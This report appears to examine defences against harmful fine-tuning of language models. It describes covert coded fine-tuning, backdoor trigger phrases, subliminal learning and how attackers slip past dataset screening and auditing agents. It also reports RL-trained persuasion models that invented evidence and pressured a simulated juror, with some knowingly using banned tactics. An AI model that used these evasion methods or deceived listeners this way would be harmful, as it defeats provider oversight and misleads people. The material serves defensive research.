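Reinforcement fine-tuning makes training data harder to screen. A supervised dataset contains the answers the model will learn to give, so a filter can check them. A customer's file for reinforcement fine-tuning may contain only prompts, and the grader, which scores the model's answers, determines what the model learns. AWS lets customers write their own grading program or use another language model as the grader. A provider that reads the prompts but doesn't check what the grader rewards could miss the harmful part of the job.

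None of this documentation includes a detection rate, so it doesn't show how well the checks work. Outside researchers have supplied some evidence. In 2025, Egler and colleagues trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's API, and all eight got past the defences then in place.

### Harmless examples, harmful datasets

Most of these filters and tests use pointwise detection, which means they judge each training example or output separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* that this approach is limited in principle, because a dataset can teach something harmful even if every example in it is harmless.

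Suppose a landlord trains a model on a thousand letters to people who applied for a flat. Some letters offer a viewing and others politely say that the flat has gone. A fair landlord might send any one of them, but all the rejections went to people with foreign names, and a model trained on the letters will learn to discriminate. A reviewer who sorts the letters by surname will see this within minutes, but one who reads them one at a time can't discover it, however careful they are.

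In symbols, let $f(x)$ be 1 if a filter objects to example $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The provider rejects a dataset $D$ of $|D|$ examples if the share of objections exceeds some limit $k$:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} f(x) > k$$

The sum depends only on how each example looks on its own. If a fair landlord could have written each of the letters, the filter can't flag them in the unfair landlord's file without also flagging them in the fair landlord's. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the original filter classified every letter correctly. Moderating the model's outputs after training has the same limitation, because the model writes one polite rejection at a time and each passes.

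*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to exchange harmful requests and answers in a coded form that content filters don't recognise. Kowal and colleagues also got harmful training past OpenAI's checks, using jailbreak-tuning on GPT-4o.

Egler and colleagues ran the data for their eight attacks through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of the datasets. One dataset hid a few harmful examples among ordinary ones from HelpSteer, a public collection published by Nvidia. The tool flagged only ordinary examples in it, such as a passage about people's fear of death. When run on HelpSteer by itself, the tool flagged 10.75% of the examples. A provider that rejected every file with a flagged example would have accepted most of the attacks and turned away an honest customer who uploaded HelpSteer.

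Pointwise filters are still worth running because they take few resources and should catch the crudest attacks, such as the openly harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training in 2023. Davies and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out detection by a reviewer who looks at the whole dataset, or who works out what a dataset might teach and then checks whether the model has learned it.

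### Auditing agents

Egler and colleagues built an automated reviewer of this kind, called a fine-tuning auditing agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it access to the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The agent investigates for as many turns as it needs, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which a job counts as suspicious.

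The agent can read individual training examples or request a summary of the whole dataset from a cheaper model, which reads the data in batches and reports anything suspicious. It can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question and compare their answers, which helps separate the effects of fine-tuning from faults the original model already had. It can also run the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, either as written or adapted to the suspected attack, and write and run short programs.

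The agent can read the training data before testing a model, guess what would set off the harmful behaviour and try it. This matters a great deal because several of the harmful models looked fairly safe when Egler and colleagues gave them the standard requests. They behaved harmfully only when a request matched the training data in some way. OpenAI and Microsoft also test finished models, but neither says that it tailors the questions to the customer's data.

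The eight attacks came from earlier research. Two teach a model to drop its refusals when it receives a particular instruction, and two teach it to communicate in coded messages. One hides a small number of harmful examples in a larger dataset. Another trains the model on insecure programs to cause emergent misalignment, and a variant confines the misbehaviour to prompts that contain a secret phrase. The last, called subliminal learning, trains the model on seemingly meaningless output from a misaligned model.

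Egler and colleagues also trained five models on benign data. They used Alpaca, HelpSteer, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure programs written for teaching. They chose some of these datasets because they are easy to mistake for attacks.

They audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, so every row in the table below is based on 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of honest ones. The false-alarm rate is how often the agent flagged an honest model, and the other percentages are how often it caught a harmful one.

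| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Its own questions to both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Examples, its own questions and tailored requests | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| The same plus summaries of the whole dataset | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| All of these plus the ability to run programs | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

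The main result is the 56.2% detection rate in the last row. The set-up closest to the providers' own tests of finished models, an agent with only the standard requests, caught about a third of that. An agent that only read the data did slightly better. Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless, because the agent had no basis for choosing its questions.

The low false-alarm columns call for some caution because, with 100 audits of honest jobs, a 1% rate means a single false alarm. The 56.2% result used a threshold score of 9, at which the agent flagged one of these audits. Raising the threshold to 10 would have removed that false alarm but cut detection to 6.2%. The strange fall to 4.2% in the row above probably has a similar cause, since a few very high scores for honest jobs can sharply reduce detection. At 5% false alarms, the last three rows are nearly the same.

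A provider might therefore do better with the simpler set-up that caught 45.3% without any false alarms. Providers could also combine audits. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to a second agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving a final score. Using only the training data and questions to the models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of harmful audits with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. The gain suggests that much of the single agent's trouble came from occasional bad judgements that other audits could correct.

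The results also depended on the choice of language model. With the same two tools and a 1% false-alarm rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely raised a false alarm but was poor at drawing out harmful behaviour. Egler and colleagues had access to a more capable model, Claude Opus 4, but its safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit coded content or material on chemical and biological weapons. A provider may have to give its auditor special permission to examine the jobs that most need an audit.

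### What the agents missed

With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once, though it did much better on some than on others. It recognised the attacks that used a particular instruction and could explain how they worked. It also learned both codes from the training examples and used them to question the model, which earlier language models had not been able to do. The more elaborate code was harder because writing a message in it required keeping track of words over a long text.

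The agent did worst on subliminal learning. The training data contains nothing that a reader could recognise as harmful, so the agent had few clues about what to test. When it did flag the model trained on this data, it often did so because the prompts were worded like an attempt to get round refusals, which was more a lucky guess than an understanding of what the data taught. Egler and colleagues consider this attack less likely in practice, partly because the attacker may need a misaligned model of the same type as the one they want to change.

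The agent usually read a small sample of a dataset, which can easily miss hidden harmful examples. If 1% of the examples are harmful and the agent reads 20 at random, the chance that it sees none of them is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. The agent caught this attack once it had summaries of the whole dataset.

The model with a secret phrase received some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues think this is because Claude's training data probably described such attacks. If they're right, the agent may be better at detecting published attacks than new ones. All eight attacks also predate the agent, so none was designed to evade it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed. Outside researchers may find weaknesses that these tests missed, as happened with TAR and RepNoise.

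This agent could also ask a model only one question at a time, so it couldn't check how the model would answer someone's objections over several rounds, as Kowal and colleagues did when they tested persuasion. All 13 jobs used supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't cover jobs in which the customer supplies a grader.

Reading the whole dataset also wouldn't reveal the context confusion that Bakman and colleagues found, because their data contains no hidden pattern. An auditor would have to guess in which other situations the model's advice might go wrong.

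### Ten malicious jobs among ten thousand

A detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false alarms may sound like a reasonable basis for rejecting jobs. How useful it is depends on how many jobs are malicious. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs and ten of them are malicious. The agent would catch about 5.6 of the ten and miss 4.4. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 honest jobs, which is about 100. The chance that a flagged job is malicious is

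$$\frac{0.562\times 10}{0.562\times 10+0.01\times 9{,}990}\approx 0.053$$

so roughly 18 of every 19 customers whose jobs the agent flagged would be honest. Lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 5% would catch 6 malicious jobs instead of 5.6, at the price of about 500 false alarms.

The number of malicious jobs in this example is only an assumption. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs were malicious, about 36% of the alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or between 3 and 540 false alarms in the example. Even this range is too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five datasets. Similarly, the combined audits raised no false alarms in 100, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 300 honest jobs.

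The example may make screening look harder than it usually is. Egler and colleagues deliberately chose attacks that pass content filters and included legitimate datasets that look suspicious. Ordinary attackers may be less skilled, and ordinary customers' data may be easier to judge.

But attackers can try again, as they can with open-weight models. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one of three attempts from separate accounts gets through is $1-0.562^3$, or about 82%. This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of detection and that the provider doesn't connect the accounts. A well-informed attacker would do better by using the kind of attack the agent catches least often. Suspending an account helps only if the provider can recognise the same person when they return.

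A simple audit, with access to the data and both models, took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average training job. Auditing all 10,000 jobs this way would cost about $10,000. Ten audits per job would cost at least $100,000, or a little over 8% of what customers paid for training. The full set of tools costs more, but Egler and colleagues don't give a price.

Handling the alarms could cost more than the audits, depending on what the provider does with them. Automatically rejecting 106 jobs to stop five or six attackers would anger many honest customers. If a person spent half an hour checking each flagged job, the work would take about 53 hours, which a large company could easily afford. A 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable for choosing jobs to review, but too high for automatic rejection. Egler and colleagues say the agent needs to reduce both kinds of error before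 a provider could deploy it.

### The cost to honest customers

Some of Egler and colleagues' false alarms weren't entirely mistaken. The model trained on Kashmiri texts did sometimes answer harmful requests, though not very usefully. Training on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals, and an agent that tests a model thoroughly will notice this. Whether to block these jobs depends on what the screening is for. The flags are false alarms if the provider wants to identify malicious customers, but at least partly right if it wants to avoid releasing unsafe models. A provider could suspend a customer only when the data looks deliberately harmful, and otherwise offer to retrain the model with added safety examples.

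Other false alarms had no such justification. The agent gave the protein dataset high scores because it mistook the answers for false medical information. A skilled auditor can also trick an ordinary model into giving a harmful answer and then blame the fine-tuning. Comparing the model with the original reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Honest customers already complain about the existing checks. On OpenAI's forum, a customer reported in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset of plans for analysing data had passed the safety tests once and then failed them with identical settings. A reply stated that OpenAI had made a change to prevent a recurrence. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer objected to spending time and money on a dataset and having it rejected a month later. These are individual complaints, and people whose jobs run smoothly rarely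 post, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

Some customers have a good reason to train on harmful text. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after a job failed because the data contained violence. Her organisation was training a classifier that needed the flagged examples. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its finished models, but the training check still rejected the data. A filter that checks each example separately will have trouble with such data, since a violent message with a correct label looks much like violent text in any other dataset.

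OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which categories their job failed, and OpenAI suggests using this information to decide what to retrain. This feedback helps honest customers, but attackers can also use it to improve their next attempt. Without it, honest customers would have to guess what went wrong, as some already do. A company could compromise by explaining a first failure in detail and sending repeated failures to a person for review.

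Privacy promises limit what a human reviewer could do. When Microsoft evaluates a dataset, it keeps only the final verdict and doesn't store the data for that purpose. Amazon said in June 2026 that its monitoring involved no human review. These promises are valuable to the many businesses that upload confidential records. But a provider that discards the data can't easily compare one job with the next, and both OpenAI and Microsoft let customers continue training a model they have already fine-tuned. An auditor that sees only the latest dataset and compares the new model only with the previous version would miss any harm done in an earlier round.

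### Restricting access

A provider can avoid some of these difficulties by checking customers before it checks their data. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes how businesses that need to process sensitive material can apply to relax the moderation settings on Nova, Amazon's own family of models. The settings cover safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Amazon keeps some controls fixed for everyone, including those that protect children and privacy. This process applies to using the models, not training them, but a provider could approve fine-tuning jobs in a similar way. A company like Ayala's could then train a classifier on violent messages without a filter blocking the job, and the provider would look more closely at an unknown customer with the same data.

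Vetting customers would reduce the number of malicious jobs that get through, but it would also lower the share of the auditing agent's alarms that are correct. If vetting kept out nine of the ten malicious customers in the earlier example, the expected number of malicious jobs that got through would fall from 4.4 to about 0.4. The agent would still flag about 100 honest jobs, so only about one alarm in 180 would be right. The provider would therefore have to judge vetting and auditing together by how many harmful models it releases.

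Vetting also burdens people without an established business behind them, such as students and independent researchers. Some would switch to open-weight models and avoid screening altogether, and OpenAI's former fine-tuning customers may do the same.

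## Does any defence protect specifically against manipulative persuasion?

As of October 2026, no published defence seems to have kept a model from manipulating people after someone deliberately trained it to do so. Researchers have trained models to persuade with less manipulation, and a related method stopped fine-tuning from making a model sycophantic. In both cases, though, the person running the training wanted to avoid the bad behaviour. The designers of TAR, RepNoise and the other main defences did not test manipulation, so there is only indirect evidence of how well their methods would prevent it.

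### What the defences cover

| Defence | Harms used to build it | Harms used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security; harmful requests in the refusal version | WMDP; HarmBench |
| RepNoise | BeaverTails; toxic text | BeaverTails; toxic text; HEx-PHI |
| Safety-data mixing | Mostly refusals of general harmful requests | General harmful requests; in one study, bad advice about privacy, equal treatment and physical safety |
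| Data filtering | Biology, medicine, viral proteins; toxic text in one case | Knowledge of those subjects; harmful requests in the toxic-text case |
| Job screening | Providers' moderation categories | Eight known attacks, partly with HEx-PHI requests |

These tests could still have covered manipulation if a benchmark they used includes it. The next table lists the category closest to manipulation in each benchmark or check.

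| Benchmark or check | Closest category |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Misinformation about ethics, law and safety; non-violent unethical behaviour |
| HarmBench | Misinformation and disinformation |
| HEx-PHI | Fraud and deception; political campaigning |
| StrongREJECT | Disinformation and deception |
| WMDP | None |
| Microsoft's checks on fine-tuning | None |
| OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models | Propaganda |

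These categories overlap with manipulative persuasion but don't measure it. A typical prompt is for a piece of text, such as an article defending a false claim, and the model passes if it refuses. The test has no listener who objects, so it can't show whether the model would use guilt or threats if its first argument failed.

Some research on defences against persuasion aims to make models harder to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs? (2026)*, for example, describes training six models to recognise rhetorical tactics so that users can't talk them out of their stated beliefs. A model trained this way could become very hard to persuade but remain as willing as before to manipulate others.

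### Do developers test modified models for manipulation?

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran an unusually demanding test on a modified version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing. Afterwards it refused almost 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

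The modified model scored slightly higher than o3, an OpenAI model with unpublished weights, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It also scored lower than o3 in computer security. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the company's "High" risk level in both fields, and these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not test persuasion. They chose biology and computer security from the three kinds of capability that OpenAI was tracking, which no longer included persuasion. But they had already built a version of the model that hardly ever refused, and they could have run APE, the test of persuasion attempts, on it without further training.

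Other developers have published less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Those tests did not cover manipulation.

A few months before the gpt-oss study, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks from new models. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

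These measures are reasonable for a service that OpenAI runs itself, but they give little protection once someone has downloaded gpt-oss.

At the time, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of the persuasion category the big change he was "definitely not okay with", partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). The gpt-oss study shows that OpenAI was still willing to run such tests, but a company can more easily skip tests that its own rules don't require.

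Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Version 3.1 (2026) still describes the threshold as "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

The company recommends only moderate security for such a model's weights, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other threats and expects society to have time to respond. OpenAI may have been less likely to track persuasion as a risk for a similar reason, since its criteria for tracking a risk include harm that is instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

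Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights, or letting someone modify them without authorisation, may allow people to remove any safeguard. Its manipulation threshold, however, concerns what a model can do, so a model could become much more willing to manipulate after fine-tuning and still stay below the threshold. Google DeepMind connects this threshold with Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on Gemini, which did not involve fine-tuning.

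European rules give manipulation more weight. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber attacks.

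METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the code. In this example policy, the developer gives outside evaluators versions of its models with minimal safety measures. Testing such a version for manipulation would give a fair idea of what a model can do once its refusals are gone. It wouldn't show how much work it takes to remove the refusals, or how much more manipulative the model could become if someone trained it to manipulate.

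### Manipulation without manipulative examples

The defences built into a model's weights mostly rely on examples of the harm they are meant to prevent, but an attacker may not need such examples to make a model manipulative. Wei, Desai and colleagues showed this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), using a game based on criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913.

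The model in training plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another language model plays a juror and, after each of three rounds, gives the probability that it would convict. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the prosecutor's reward is the total change in that probability. A judge model then checks each conversation for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues consider misaligned. Some of the 11 distort the truth, for instance by misrepresenting evidence or inventing it, which is fairly easy to recognise because the list is fixed. Others put improper pressure on the juror, for instance by making threats or impersonating an authority.

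Before training, Qwen3-4B raised a sceptical juror's probability of convicting by 49 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86. The number of claims they invented per game also rose, from about one to more than six. They invented more claims even in two games they had not trained on, one in which a seller tries to interest a buyer in a house and one in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

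In 8,800 conversations, false information, misrepresentation and pressure to change one's belief were among the strategies most closely associated with large shifts, after allowing for differences between cases and models. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts. The reward did not depend on whether the winning methods were honest. The juror was a language model, so people may respond differently to the same tactics.

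Not every invented claim was a deliberate lie. Wei and colleagues asked each model whether the claims it had invented were true. The models became worse at recognising these claims as false as training went on, and did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. A safeguard against deliberate deception alone would therefore miss some of the false claims.

### What this means for the existing defences

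RepNoise scrambles a model's activations on harmful answers, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning on harmful text. In the Old Bailey game, the only manipulative text is what the model writes while it looks for arguments that work. RepNoise had already failed when the attacker switched to a different kind of harmful text, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand an attack that supplies no harmful text.

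A developer could try to build TAR around pairs of messages with the same goal, one honest and one manipulative, and train the model to keep preferring the honest one after an attack. This would protect the right distinction, but TAR used the same approach for refusals, where the improvement was small, and the pairs would be hard to write. A hotel that tells customers it has only two rooms left is giving them useful information if that is true and creating false urgency if it has forty. The words are the same in both cases, so a defence that learns only from the text can't tell them apart.

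Removing persuasive skill before release looks even less promising, because a little fine-tuning may restore it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion (2026)* found that about ten training passes over a set of claims and supporting arguments increased a model's effect on people's attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, a moderate amount. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models (2025)* reports that training a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters on about 2,700 examples made its average persuasive effect on another language model comparable to that of larger models, though still below the best ones. But in the earlier British experiments on political persuasion, fine-tuning on 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing.

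Safety-data mixing has a better chance if the added examples show honest persuasion instead of refusals. A charity training a model to write appeals still needs it to write them, so the examples would have to be appeals that move people without inventing a deadline or a dying child. A small number might be enough, as it was for Bakman and colleagues' privacy advice, but the provider would have to know what each customer's model can truthfully claim.

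Job screening also has trouble with persuasion, because businesses, charities, political campaigns and health agencies all have lawful reasons to train persuasive models. A provider can reject bomb-making instructions without asking why the customer uploaded them, but it can't do that with sales scripts. Reading the whole dataset would help if the scripts contained obvious threats or contradicted one another, but it would help much less if the customer uploaded ordinary tasks and a grader that rewarded sales.

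The usual tests would also miss much of the problem. *A Few Steps Further (2026)* defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general abilities. That definition suits someone who wants help with a weapon, but the prosecutor in the Old Bailey game has accepted a legitimate task and has nothing to refuse. Its refusal count would not have changed as it invented more. Hossain and colleagues, who built TamperBench around refusals, note that other kinds of safeguard can also reduce misuse.

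### Penalising the means

All these problems get easier if the defence has a narrower target than persuasion. Developers don't need to prevent a model from changing minds if they can prevent it from deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, and Wei and colleagues made some progress with this. They subtracted a penalty from the prosecutor's reward for each misaligned strategy that the judge model found:

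$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probabilities of convicting before the first round and after the third, and $r_f$ is the score for correct format. The value of $x_k$ is 1 if misaligned strategy $k$ appears anywhere in the conversation and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an honest argument would raise the juror's probability from 10% to 60%, and an invented witness would raise it to 85%. Leaving out the format score, the honest argument scores 0.5, which beats the invented witness's 0.45 (0.75 minus the penalty of 0.3). But if the honest argument would raise the probability only to 40%, it scores 0.3 and the lie wins. The penalty therefore deters lying least when the honest case is weak, which is also when people are most tempted to lie.

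Another weakness of the formula is that it doesn't count repeated lies. Once the prosecutor has invented one witness, $x_k$ is already 1 for false information, so inventing five more adds nothing to the penalty. This may partly explain why the penalties reduced coercive strategies more than dishonest ones, though Wei and colleagues did not test that explanation. An obvious next experiment would be to penalise each invented claim separately.

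After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When the models first learned from 614 clean conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 60%. The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. The amount by which they shifted the juror's belief grew by 26% to 27% with the penalty alone, and by 31% and 49% when the clean conversations were added.

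The effects of milder measures didn't last. Giving the models definitions of the acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced misaligned strategies by 6% and 14% before the persuasion training began. Training on clean conversations reduced them further, by 16% to 45%. When the models then trained on belief change alone, they soon went back to manipulation, though those that learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat less manipulative than the rest. Some models identified the unacceptable strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

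Models taught to spot invented claims became almost perfect at it, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalised models manipulated less without getting much better at recognising invented claims. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model which can identify manipulation in a test will avoid it in a conversation.

These results may overstate how well the penalties work, because the same language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, assigned the penalties, counted the misaligned strategies afterwards and played the juror. The prosecutors could have learned to use tactics that this model fails to detect. A different judge, or a sample of conversations labelled by people, would be a better check on the trained models.

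The main experiments also assume a trainer who wants to avoid manipulation. Someone with the weights could continue training without the penalty, and manipulation might soon return, as it did after the clean demonstrations. An API provider that offers reinforcement fine-tuning has more control, because it could add its own penalty to the customer's grader and run a judge on every practice conversation. To catch invented claims, the judge would need a list of claims the customer can honestly make about its product or charity, which many customers could supply.

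### Protecting against an unwanted trait

A provider could also change how the model learns from a customer's examples. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves it out when people use the finished model. If the instruction asks for flattery, for example, it makes flattering replies more likely from the start, so the model can fit the examples with smaller changes to its weights.

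In the earlier one-weight example, the slope of the loss was $-(1-p)$, where $p$ was the model's probability for the desired answer. If a model gives a flattering reply a probability of 0.1, the push on the weight is 0.9 in size. If an instruction to flatter raises that probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1.

*Shifting the Gradient (2026)* reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic examples raised a model's sycophancy score from 1.6 to 94.1. With inoculation, the score after fine-tuning averaged 5.6 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.1, depending on the instruction included in the training examples. The method worked best when every example had the same instruction. Varying the instruction was the main reason the protection looked weaker in other experiments.

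Activation steering can serve the same purpose. The trainer adds the model's internal pattern for the trait during fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it, and removes the pattern afterwards. The pattern must capture the trait well, which Chang and colleagues' pattern for persuasion apparently did not. Manipulation may not correspond to a single pattern either.

Sycophancy is also an easier case because a model almost never needs it, whereas a customer who trains a sales assistant wants it to become more persuasive. If the added instruction asks for manipulation, the model may associate everything it learns from the examples with that instruction, and lose the legitimate skill along with the manipulation when the instruction is removed. A simple test would be to check whether honest persuasion improves as much with inoculation as without it.

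Providers may find the extra instruction most useful for customers who mean no harm, such as those whose training on factual arguments might otherwise make a model argue for conspiracy theories. An attacker with open weights would leave the instruction out.

### Auditing the finished model

A provider can test how a model behaves after fine-tuning instead of judging what its dataset will teach it. An auditing agent could give the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless tasks, such as using a list of facts about two phone contracts to persuade a simulated customer to choose one of them. It could then count the invented facts, threats, appeals to guilt and false claims of urgency in each model's messages. This would catch a sales assistant that had learned to lie, even if every example in its fine-tuning data looked acceptable.

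The count depends on a reliable judge. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against 499 model messages, using 5,401 labels from crowd workers as well as labels from experts and their own team. They did this only for conversations about public policy, so they did not use the judge to count manipulative messages about finance or health. A provider would need similar checks for sales, fundraising and any other use it wanted to audit.

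Simulated customers are another source of error. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. This exaggeration matters more if the provider rejects every model that exceeds a fixed rate of manipulation than if the auditor compares two models with the same simulated customers, because then it should affect both.

An audit also can't cover situations the auditor doesn't think to test. A model might behave well with a confident customer and exploit a lonely one, so the simulated customers would have to differ in more than their opinions.

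### A test that would decide the matter

Researchers already have most of what they need to test whether a defence works against manipulation. They could take a model that rarely manipulates people, apply the defence to one copy and leave another unchanged. Before fine-tuning, the two copies should be about equally good at honest persuasion. Otherwise a defence like TAR could appear to prevent manipulation only because it had damaged the model's ability to write.

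Both copies would then go through the same fine-tuning, with the same limits on data, training steps and number of attempts. A fair test would include a business that trains on honest sales conversations, a trainer who rewards changes of belief however the model achieves them, and, most importantly, an attacker who knows how the defence works and tries to get round it. For that attacker, the researchers should report the defence's worst result as well as its average.

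The first measurement would be how often each model attempts to persuade people of harmful things. APE could provide this if some of its simulated users began by accepting the harmful claim. The next would be how often the models manipulate people during legitimate tasks. The simplest measure of protection is

$$P=(m_U^{\text{after}}-m_U^{\text{before}})-(m_D^{\text{after}}-m_D^{\text{before}})$$

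where $m$ is the share of messages that contain a manipulative tactic, $U$ stands for the undefended model and $D$ for the defended one. If fine-tuning raised the share from 9% to 30% in the undefended model and from 9% to 14% in the defended one, the defence would have prevented 16 percentage points of the increase.

A difference that large can be detected with a small sample. Akbulut and colleagues found rates of 30.3% and 8.8% under different instructions, and telling those apart takes only about 50 independent messages from each model at the usual standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power). Messages in the same conversation aren't independent, so 50 conversations per model would be a safer minimum. Telling 30% from 25% would take about 1,250 independent messages per model.

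The last measurement, the effect on people, would be much more expensive. If changes in belief had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a three-point difference between the two models would take about 1,090 participants per model. Without this measurement, though, researchers could put a lot of effort into suppressing tactics that have little effect and overlook the ones that work.

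Evaluations should measure participants' actions as well as their stated opinions. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment, for example to support a cause or try a food supplement. The researchers told participants afterwards that the causes and supplements were fictitious. They also found that results from one country may not apply in another, as participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

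With real people, the topics would have to be harmless, so the experiment could not show directly whether a defence would stop a model from recruiting someone into violence. Researchers could test persuasion about policies and products on both real people and simulated listeners, and test dangerous topics on simulated listeners only. If the simulated listeners gave about the same results as people on the harmless topics, their results on the dangerous ones would be easier to believe.

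The defended model would also have to remain useful. After the honest business's fine-tuning, it should be about as good at honest persuasion as the undefended model when both are tested on the same people and products.
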